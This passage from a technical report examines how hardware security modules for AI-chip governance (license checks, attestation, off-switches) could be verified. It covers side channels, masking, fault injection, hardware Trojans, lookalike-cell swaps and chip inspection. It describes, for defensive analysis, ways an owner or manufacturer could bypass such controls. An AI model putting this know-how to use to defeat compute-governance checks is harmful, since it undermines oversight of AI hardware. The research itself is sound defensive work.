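FastPath also found a previously unknown leak in cv32e40s, a processor designed for security applications. The processor has a mode that makes division always take the same time. But the operands of every instruction appeared on the wires to the data memory, even when the instruction did not use memory. A "valid" signal made the memory ignore them, but a faulty or malicious block on the same wires could have read them. Deutschmann and colleagues reported the leak and helped the developers fix it. An accelerator with units from several suppliers could have the same weakness.

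### From timing to power

Even a complete proof about digital signals does not rule out physical leaks. Tan, Fisseha and colleagues verified a small unit inside a processor in *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (2023). The unit decrypts its inputs, computes on them and encrypts the result, without any software of its own. Using commercial tools, they proved that correct versions leak nothing through digital signals, whatever program runs, and caught the leaks in four deliberately flawed versions. Their proof does not cover power use, electromagnetic emission or frequency throttling.

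Throttling turns a power leak into a timing leak. If a chip slows its clock when it draws too much power, and its power draw depends on a secret, the running time in seconds also depends on the secret. The number of cycles stays the same, so a cycle-accurate model shows no difference.

Power consumption depends on data because a wire draws a burst of current when it changes from 0 to 1 or back. Each burst is tiny, but statistical analysis of many operations can recover a key, as Marvell's simulations of an unprotected AES circuit showed (section 6). A module's owner can collect as many measurements as they like.

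### Masking and the probing model

Masking splits each secret into random shares. With two shares, the chip stores a bit s as s₀ and s₁, where s₀ is a new random bit and s₁ = s ⊕ s₀ (⊕ is XOR, which gives 1 when its inputs differ). Each share is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever s is, so neither alone reveals anything about s. Arithmetic masking, which some post-quantum signature circuits use, replaces XOR with addition modulo a fixed number.

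The probing model represents power measurement as an attacker who can read any d wires in a circuit. The circuit is secure if the joint distribution of the values on those wires does not depend on the secret. Protection against d probes requires at least d + 1 shares. Most published proofs for large circuits use d = 1.

Computing on shares takes care. Suppose a circuit has to compute a AND b from shares a₀, a₁, b₀ and b₁, and write xy for x AND y. The result is:

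ab = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁

The circuit must never put the whole sum on one wire, so it uses a new random bit r to produce two shares of the result:

c₀ = a₀b₀ ⊕ (a₀b₁ ⊕ r)

c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ (a₁b₀ ⊕ r)

XORing c₀ and c₁ cancels r and gives ab. Once the circuit has settled, no single wire reveals anything about a or b, so the circuit passes the test for d = 1.

### Leaks before signals settle

Signals take different times to pass through gates and wires. Suppose r was 0 and its new value arrives late. The wire for c₀ then briefly carries:

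a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ = a₀(b₀ ⊕ b₁) = a₀b

This temporary value, called a glitch, is always 0 if b is 0. If b is 1, it equals a₀, which is 1 half the time. The average power use therefore depends on b, although the settled circuit is secure.

The usual repair is to store a₀b₁ ⊕ r in a register before combining it with a₀b₀, so that r is always mixed in first. Domain-oriented masking, a common scheme for masked hardware, works this way. Without the register, synthesis software might also regroup the formula as (a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁) ⊕ r, which is logically equivalent but puts a₀b on a wire even after the circuit settles. A check of the RTL would miss this leak because it exists only in the netlist.

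Registers can leak too. If a register holds s₀ and the circuit overwrites it with s₁, the register's power use depends on whether the bit changes. The bit changes exactly when s₀ ⊕ s₁, which is s, equals 1.

The robust probing model adds glitches, these transitions, or both. To cover glitches, it assumes that a probe on a wire reveals every register output or circuit input that feeds the wire through gates. Without the extra register, a probe on c₀ would reveal both b₀ and b₁, so the circuit would fail. The glitch assumption can cause false alarms, because a wire cannot glitch when none of the signals feeding it have changed. Some newer tools therefore track which signals are stable.

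### Masked designs that tools have checked

*aLEAKator* (Amiot, Meunier and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that checks circuits for leaks through glitches, transitions and stable signals. The tool simulates a design one cycle at a time, using symbols for the secrets and random masks, and checks whether any probe's observations could depend on a secret.

The largest cipher circuit they checked was an AES design with domain-oriented masking. The new tool verified the first 21 of the design's 216 cycles in 30 seconds, while an earlier tool, Coco, took 26.5 minutes. Beyond that point, Coco timed out on cycle 22 and the new tool stopped after cycle 23. Loading the key and the message takes 16 cycles, so these proofs cover only the start of the encryption.

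Both tools also found a leak in a masked version of Prince, a smaller cipher. A glitch in a control signal caused the leak. After Coco's developers fixed the design, the new tool verified three cycles, but it raised an apparent false alarm by the fifth cycle, which Coco had verified.

Amiot and colleagues also checked masked software on five small processors, including Ibex. They found leaks in two short routines and repaired them until the tool reported none. In power measurements on two Arm processors, the original routines leaked and the repaired ones showed no leak, which is good evidence that the model captures the effects that matter on those chips. For a complete AES program, they produced a version that is secure only under the simpler model, which leaves out glitches and transitions. The tool can analyze the full program under the stronger model in 19 to 39 minutes, but they had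 not written a version that would pass.

The result also depends on how many bits a single probe reads. If a designer masks all eight bits of a byte with the same random bit, each bit is secure by itself, but the whole byte can take only two values, the secret and its inverse. A tool that probes one bit at a time would pass this design, so Amiot and colleagues recommend checking whole words.

Large designs require weaker checks. The tool Prolead simulates a circuit with many random inputs and applies statistical tests. It can process whole ciphers, but it never gives a proof, only a degree of confidence that depends on the number of inputs. *Controller Datapath Aware Verification of Masked Hardware Generated via High Level Synthesis* (2026) points out that tools such as Coco and VERICA assume fixed data paths. If a controller reuses the same circuits for different steps, these tools consider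 executions that the design can't perform, which can cause false alarms.

The most relevant large design is Adams Bridge, Caliptra's accelerator for post-quantum cryptography. It has 1.17 million cells, whereas exact tools typically handle fewer than 5,000. *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware* therefore begins with a simple test that flags any wire that depends on both shares of a secret for further analysis. A wire that depends on only one share reveals nothing about the secret. One pass over all 30 masked modules took 8.7 seconds. Following dependencies through registers into later cycles flagged 12 more modules.

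For one module of 5,543 cells, the closer check of 363 suspicious wires took about three minutes. It proved 198 secure and left 165 for the designers to examine. Some of these may be harmless, because the test is stricter than necessary.

But this analysis leaves out glitches, so even the 198 wires could leak before they settle. A governance module that signed its reports with a post-quantum scheme would need this kind of masked arithmetic, and nobody appears to have verified a full-size circuit for it with glitches included. Masking also depends on good random numbers. If the generator fails and r is always 0, c₀ equals a₀b even after the circuit settles.

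### When gates give wrong answers

A fault can make a security guarantee fail even when its proof is correct. In the multiplexer circuit from section 2, the secret never reaches the output because the control register s is always 0. If a fault changes s to 1, the secret passes through at the next clock tick. The proof covered every state the working circuit can reach, but the fault put the circuit in a state outside that set. Similarly, a fault could set `permit` to 1 when the allowance is zero.

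Any proof about faults needs a fault model, which specifies how many signals may go wrong, which ones, when, and whether each flips or sticks at 0 or 1. A solver can then compare a normal copy of the circuit with a faulty one, searching for inputs and faults that make the outputs differ without raising an alarm. If none exist, the circuit resists every fault in the model.

Countermeasures rely on redundancy. A designer could, for instance, store `permit` as one of two eight-bit patterns that differ in every bit, and stop the chip if any other pattern appears. Changing "stop" into "permit" would then take eight flips, and fewer would produce an invalid pattern and stop the chip. But some gate has to turn the pattern into a single signal that controls the arithmetic units, and one fault there could bypass the scheme. The check therefore has to include the logic that reads the protected value.

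The check should also use the netlist. Redundant logic has no effect in a working circuit, so synthesis software may remove it unless the designer prevents this. *SYNFI* (2022), co-written by Google researchers, presents a tool that analyzes netlists for this reason, and applies it to OpenTitan. The researchers found critical weaknesses in the AES block, which had no fault protection at the time. They designed countermeasures, checked them with the same tool and contributed them to the project. They also confirmed that the controller that manages the chip's lifecycle was already adequately protected.

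*SCRAMBLE-CFI* (2023) reports that OpenTitan also uses error-correcting codes to protect data and instructions in memory, on the buses and in the processor's registers. The processor also recalculates the address of the next instruction and raises an error if the two results differ. These measures do not cover faults in the logic that executes instructions. To detect those faults, a chip maker can add a second Ibex core, which runs the same program a few cycles behind the first, and circuitry that compares their outputs. Because of the delay, a brief disturbance hits the two cores at different points in the program. The second core more than doubles the processor's area, but the processor would still be a tiny part of an AI accelerator.

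All these results hold only for the faults in the model. A circuit that resists any single flip may fail when two signals flip together, which can happen if their wires run side by side in the layout. A netlist does not show where the wires run. Fault protection can also interfere with masking, for example when an alarm depends on the value of a secret, so engineers have to check the two together, which VERICA supports.

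Attackers with physical access have defeated attestation in deployed products. FlexHEG relies on its Secure Enclosure to keep such attackers out. Petrie's off-switch has thousands of blocks and depends on their faults being largely independent, so a fault model for it would have to include disturbances that affect many blocks at once.

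## From a verified design to a chip that others can trust

A proof about RTL covers only the design's source code. Before that code becomes a chip in a data center, software translates it into gates and then into layout shapes, engineers add test circuits, a foundry manufactures the chip, and someone loads its keys and firmware. Any of these steps can open an information path that the proof didn't cover. Checks exist for most of them, but they become more expensive and less conclusive as the design gets closer to silicon.

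### From RTL to layout

Chip makers routinely use equivalence checking to compare the netlist with the RTL. A tool pairs each register in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist, then uses a solver to prove that the logic feeding both registers computes the same function. If every pair matches and both designs start in the same state, the two designs produce the same output values in every cycle. Noninterference in the clocked model depends only on those values, so it carries over to the netlist.

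Masking and fault protection do not carry over in this way, because synthesis can undo them without changing any settled value (section 7). Unspecified values can also lead to leaks. A designer may write that an output "doesn't matter" while a `valid` signal is 0, and the synthesis software then connects that output to whatever needs the fewest gates, which might be a wire carrying the key. An equivalence checker accepts any choice the RTL allows, including this one. Repeating the information-flow check on the netlist catches such leaks, although the netlist is larger and much harder to read.

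Engineers usually add test circuits during or after synthesis. These include scan chains (section 1) and sometimes built-in self-test, circuitry that exercises a block and compresses its responses into a short code. With test mode on, the netlist behaves differently from the RTL, so engineers normally run the equivalence check with test mode off. The check can therefore pass even though a scan chain leads from a key register to a pin.

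Taint tracking on the final netlist can find that path if the engineer lets the test-mode signal take any value. *Property Specific Information Flow Analysis for Hardware Security Verification*, by Hu, Ardeshiricham and colleagues, also includes rules that apply only in certain modes. In its example, an AES circuit is allowed to send intermediate results to an output only during debugging. A governance module that relied on such a rule would also need proof that nobody can turn on debug mode once the chip holds real keys.

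Memories, fuses, clock generators and physical random number generators often come from a supplier as finished layouts. The proof uses a simplified model of each one in which, for example, a memory loses its contents when the power goes off, or reading a fuse always takes one cycle. Equivalence checking treats these blocks as black boxes and does not test whether the models are right. Engineers need circuit simulations and measurements of real chips to test that.

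Once the layout is complete, software extracts its transistors and wires and compares them with the netlist. This step, called layout-versus-schematic checking, confirms the connections but does not detect electrical interference between neighboring wires.

An outsider who doubts the chip maker's results could rerun the design software and compare the output. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that the software may produce a different result each time, and cite a figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for running it on a single modern design. A small governance module would need far less computing, but its layout would still have to match the one inside the full chip.

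### Hidden logic in purchased blocks

Chip designers buy many of their circuit blocks from other companies. A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit hidden in such a block or added later. It usually stays dormant until a rare event triggers it, and ordinary tests are unlikely to cause that event.

Hu, Mao and colleagues, in *Detecting Hardware Trojans with Gate-Level Information-Flow Tracking*, used GLIFT, the gate-level method from section 3, to look for forbidden flows instead of triggers. They tested it on 11 circuits with planted Trojans from a public collection. One was an AES circuit that broadcasts its key by radio after a 128-bit counter reaches a set value, which would take far longer than any test could run. They marked the key as tainted and tried to prove that the taint never reaches the transmitting pin. The proof failed, and the analysis led them to a hidden register and the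 signal that activates it. When they simulated the circuit with that signal on, the taint bit showed when the pin was carrying key bits and when its activity was harmless.

An RSA circuit needed the opposite rule. Its Trojan replaces the user's key with the attacker's, so the user's key no longer affects the ciphertext. Hu, Mao and colleagues therefore tried to prove that the user's key always taints the ciphertext, and that proof failed too. For a license check, a similar rule could require that `permit` be 1 only if taint from a license has reached it.

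Such a rule reverses the guarantee that taint tracking normally gives. If the ciphertext is untainted, the key certainly has no effect on it, so a violation of the rule is strong evidence of a problem. But taint tracking can report flows that do not exist, so proving that the rule holds does not establish that the key affects the ciphertext.

Each of the 11 proofs took 5 to 17 minutes. The method requires RTL or a netlist, and it does not cover Trojans that leak information through power use or stop the chip from working. An accelerator's owner might worry about a disabled chip as much as a regulator worries about leaked keys.

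Locating a Trojan in a large design can take longer than detecting it. Hu, Ardeshiricham and colleagues suggest a binary search, which works because naive taint rules raise an alarm even when the Trojan's trigger is off. The engineer applies naive rules to half of the modules and precise rules to the rest, then swaps them. The alarm appears when the suspicious logic is in the naive half, so the engineer divides that half and repeats the test. If the logic responsible were all in one place, about 20 rounds would narrow a million gates down to one. A harmless path can produce the same pattern, so a person still has to judge what the search finds.

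### Fabrication

A foundry employee, or anyone who can alter the files sent to the foundry, can change a design after all these checks. Factory tests are a weak defense because they are designed to find accidental defects. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) points out that engineers generate those tests from the original netlist, which contains no Trojan. Extra circuits meant to detect tampering may not help either, since whoever alters the chip can alter them too.

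The most direct check is to take a finished chip apart. A laboratory removes one layer at a time, images each with an electron microscope, and compares the images with the layout. This destroys the chip, so the laboratory can check only a sample of chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues report in *Verification for International AI Governance* that no known non-destructive technique can image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip, and that nobody can prove that two such chips are identical.

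What a sample can show depends on how many chips an adversary needs to alter. If a fraction f of the chips contains a change that imaging always reveals, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n chips is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of chips are altered, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one chip in a million is altered, the chance falls to 0.03 percent. Sampling therefore suits Petrie's off-switch, whose main goal is to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, which is at least 1 percent of a million-chip production run. Sampling is much less useful where one altered chip could expose data from an entire cluster. Harack and colleagues consider inspection after manufacture infeasible as a defense in that case.

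The formula also assumes that imaging reveals every change, which is not always true. Layouts consist mostly of standard cells, ready-made shapes for simple functions such as XOR. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) studied how easily someone could replace one cell with another that looks the same but does something different. It used public images of four chips, made with 90 to 28 nanometer processes, and scored pairs of cells by how closely the positions of their vertical connections matched. A score of 1 means the connections look identical.

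| Process | Average similarity | Pairs with a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 |

Many of the closest pairs consist of a function and its inverse. To see how much damage a swap could do, Dorschel and colleagues laid out OpenTitan's Ibex core in two of these processes. Replacing just two or three cells with lookalikes made the processor treat all software as fully privileged. They did not manufacture the altered chips, but judging by existing images of the cells, this kind of inspection would miss the change.

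A sharper microscope might not solve the problem, because the similarity comes largely from the cell designs. Dorschel and colleagues recommend the cheaper remedy of identifying the lookalike pairs in advance and telling the design software to avoid them. AI accelerators use much finer processes than 28 nanometers, and this study does not show how similar their cells are. The study also leaves out changes to the chemical doping of transistors, which ordinary images may not show.

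Even perfect images of a chip have to be matched to the verified RTL. Baker and colleagues describe how a laboratory could first match the images to the claimed layout, then reconstruct the circuit from that layout and match it to the netlist. To save time, the laboratory could image different layers on different copies of the chip and examine only the security module. But they list the complete check, from scanned hardware back to the design's source code, as an open research problem. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews countermeasures across design and manufacturing and concludes that no single one gives enough protection.

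### Keys and firmware

Each chip that attests needs its own private key. If factory equipment creates the key and writes it into the chip, anyone who controls that equipment can keep a copy, and no proof about the chip will reveal this. If the chip creates its own key, the key never has to leave the chip, but its strength depends on the chip's random number generator. Either way, somebody has to certify that the public key belongs to a genuine chip, and a corrupt certifier could approve a key that belongs to a software imitation.

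A license check needs only a public key. Petrie's design fixes that key in the wiring, which reduces the risk that someone later loads the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. An inspector could also then read the key from the layout.

Firmware updates can open new information flows even if the circuit never changes. Secure boot confirms who signed an update, but the signer is normally the chip's designer. Baker and colleagues consider a verifying state that does not trust the designer. That state would need a way to revoke the designer's signing keys and to know which firmware digest to expect in an attestation report. They suggest that both sides compute the expected digest together, on a system that keeps the owner's code private.

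The first piece of boot code takes part in measuring itself, so a malicious version could report the digest of the legitimate one. Baker and colleagues say that inspectors may have to image the memory that holds this code. Attestation also describes the chip only at the moment it answers. To cover the time between attestations, Baker and colleagues propose a hardware counter that increases in every cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware and can never go down.

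### When the design is a trade secret

Nearly every check in this section requires access to the RTL, the netlist or the layout, and accelerator makers publish none of these for their leading products. Outsiders can rely on the vendor, send in an evaluator all sides accept, or insist on an open design.

| Arrangement | Who can check the design | What everyone else has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor self-certification | The vendor | The vendor's honesty and competence |
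| Agreed evaluator | The vendor and the evaluator | The evaluator, and that the vendor disclosed the real design |
| Open design | Anyone | That the manufactured chip matches the published design |

Vendor self-certification is the cheapest option and the one that exists today. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the ARIA study described in section 1, notes that Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each GPU and appears to have formally verified their security logic. A regulator without access to the design cannot rerun those proofs or judge their assumptions.

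An evaluator could do both under a confidentiality agreement. For domestic regulation, a licensed laboratory might be enough. Rival states would have more trouble agreeing on a laboratory, and Harack and colleagues expect strong resistance to mutual inspection of leading chip production, because it could expose trade secrets that governments treat as matters of national security. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that the necessary disclosures may be less significant than they first appear, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design information for leading chips.

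Making the design public removes the need to choose an evaluator and allows public rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. Harack and colleagues suggest that this could produce more thorough testing than even great powers could manage alone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends developing an open module and also urges companies to publish the designs of existing ones, such as the processor that manages Nvidia's GPUs.

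Publishing only the module keeps the rest of the accelerator secret, which manufacturers are more likely to accept. But Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip without controlling anything. An evaluator would still need to see enough of the closed design to confirm that the key has no other way out and that `permit` controls the arithmetic units. Combining an open module with a confidential inspection of its connections seems most practical for an accelerator, because outsiders then have to take fairly little on trust.

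### Certificates and proofs

Certification schemes exist for security hardware, but the formal evidence they require falls well short of what the methods in this report can provide. Common Criteria, an international scheme, has seven standard assurance levels. A laboratory checks a product against the manufacturer's written security claims. Only the top two levels require a formal model of the product's security policy, and even the highest requires formal work only down to a high-level design, well above RTL. The laboratory assesses leakage by trying to attack the product, assuming a more capable attacker at higher levels.

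FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, requires a finite-state model of the module's states and the events that move it between them. This model does not prove that the module's keys stay secret. The standard also has a section on leaks through power use, timing and emissions, but NIST, the US standards agency, had no approved tests for that section when it first published its list in 2020.

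The FIPS 140 program also rates resistance to physical tampering, which information-flow proofs do not cover. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating, all sold by IBM or Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had defeated an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar certification process for FlexHEG's Guarantee Processor.

A certificate records that a laboratory examined a particular version of a product and that this version met the scheme's requirements. The laboratory tests the real device, so it may notice problems that a model of the design leaves out, but it has time to try only some attacks. A proof covers every run of the model, and anyone who has the files can check it again, but it does not show whether the device matches the model.

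Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component that stores keys and signs attestations, had a high security certification, but Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke it in 2020. The attack recovered a private key from small variations in the time the module took to produce ECDSA signatures. Parfait's proof (section 4) rules out this kind of leak. A certificate for a governance module would be more informative if it listed the flow properties the manufacturer had proved, the assumptions behind the proofs, and the exact netlist and firmware they cover.

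### Can AI chips' own security features be trusted?

Baker and colleagues raise a broader doubt about building governance into accelerators. Drawing on published work and 18 expert interviews, they describe six layers of evidence that states could use to verify an AI agreement. One layer consists of the security features inside AI chips. The others are taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work. They judge that the chips' own features are unlikely to be robust in the current or next generation, for six reasons:

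| Reason | Details |
|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technology. |
| Poor security practices | Companies rarely hire leading outside laboratories to attack their hardware, and leading AI chips have no region used only for security. |
| Pressure for performance | Security features can slow a chip down or delay its release. |
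| Untrusted suppliers | The verifying state may trust neither the designer nor the foundry. |
| Untrusted surroundings | The chip's owner controls the building and the software around it. |
| Flaws that cannot be patched | Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. |

The track record is more mixed than the other reasons suggest, and it comes mostly from processors and phones rather than AI accelerators. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some products have improved, including iPhones, whose secure boot has become much harder to defeat. Better verification would also help with design flaws, but it would do little about a dishonest foundry or the cost of replacing chips, which are the problems Baker and colleagues regard as inherent.

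They mainly argue that an accelerator has to run AI workloads and check them on the same chip, so anyone who wants stronger security features may have to delay, redesign or replace the whole accelerator, against the manufacturer's commercial interest. They expect that without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will have irreparable flaws that owners can exploit to bypass them.

Advocates of dedicated modules agree with much of this and propose separating the two jobs. Petrie and Aarne argue that a Guarantee Processor would be under less pressure to be fast, and that its maker could publish the design without revealing the accelerator's secrets. They suggest three ways to make tampering by its manufacturer harder to hide. Inspectors could compare scans of randomly chosen chips with the open design. The module could use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic is configured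 after manufacture and whose regular grid may make it easier to inspect. Or each system could contain three processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority, although each additional supplier is another party that could sabotage the system.

A separate module would also be cheaper to replace. If it took the place of the network interface, as Petrie and Aarne propose, a data center could swap a faulty module and keep the accelerator. But the module could be easier to disconnect, which is why FlexHEG needs a secure enclosure.

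The strongest objection to this reply is that a chip simple enough to inspect may be too slow. Harack and colleagues say that inspectors can reliably image only fairly simple chips made with older processes, which are slower. Yet Petrie and Aarne want the Guarantee Processor to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, and modern network interfaces handle up to 800 gigabits per second. A module fast enough to recheck that work and keep up with the network might need the kind of advanced manufacturing that makes inspection difficult. A module that only counted work, checked licenses and signed reports could be far simpler, so the case for dedicated hardware is strongest when the hardware has few duties.

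Some recent proposals do not need a chip that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that processes a cluster's network traffic, with passive optical splitters that let the parties observe the components they do not trust. The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies on off-the-shelf parts and on inspectors who check that devices are properly wired and installed but do not examine their silicon. These systems could take over some attestation and usage reporting, but by themselves they would not stop a stolen chip from running elsewhere, as an embedded license check is meant to do.

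How much trust a module needs also depends on what it has to prevent. Ansari argues that the right standard is evidence of tampering, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, rather than hardware that nobody can defeat. That standard is realistic for physical changes that an owner would have to repeat on thousands of chips, because inspectors would probably find some of them. It works less well for signing keys, because someone who copied them at the factory could forge reports for thousands of chips without leaving evidence on any of them.
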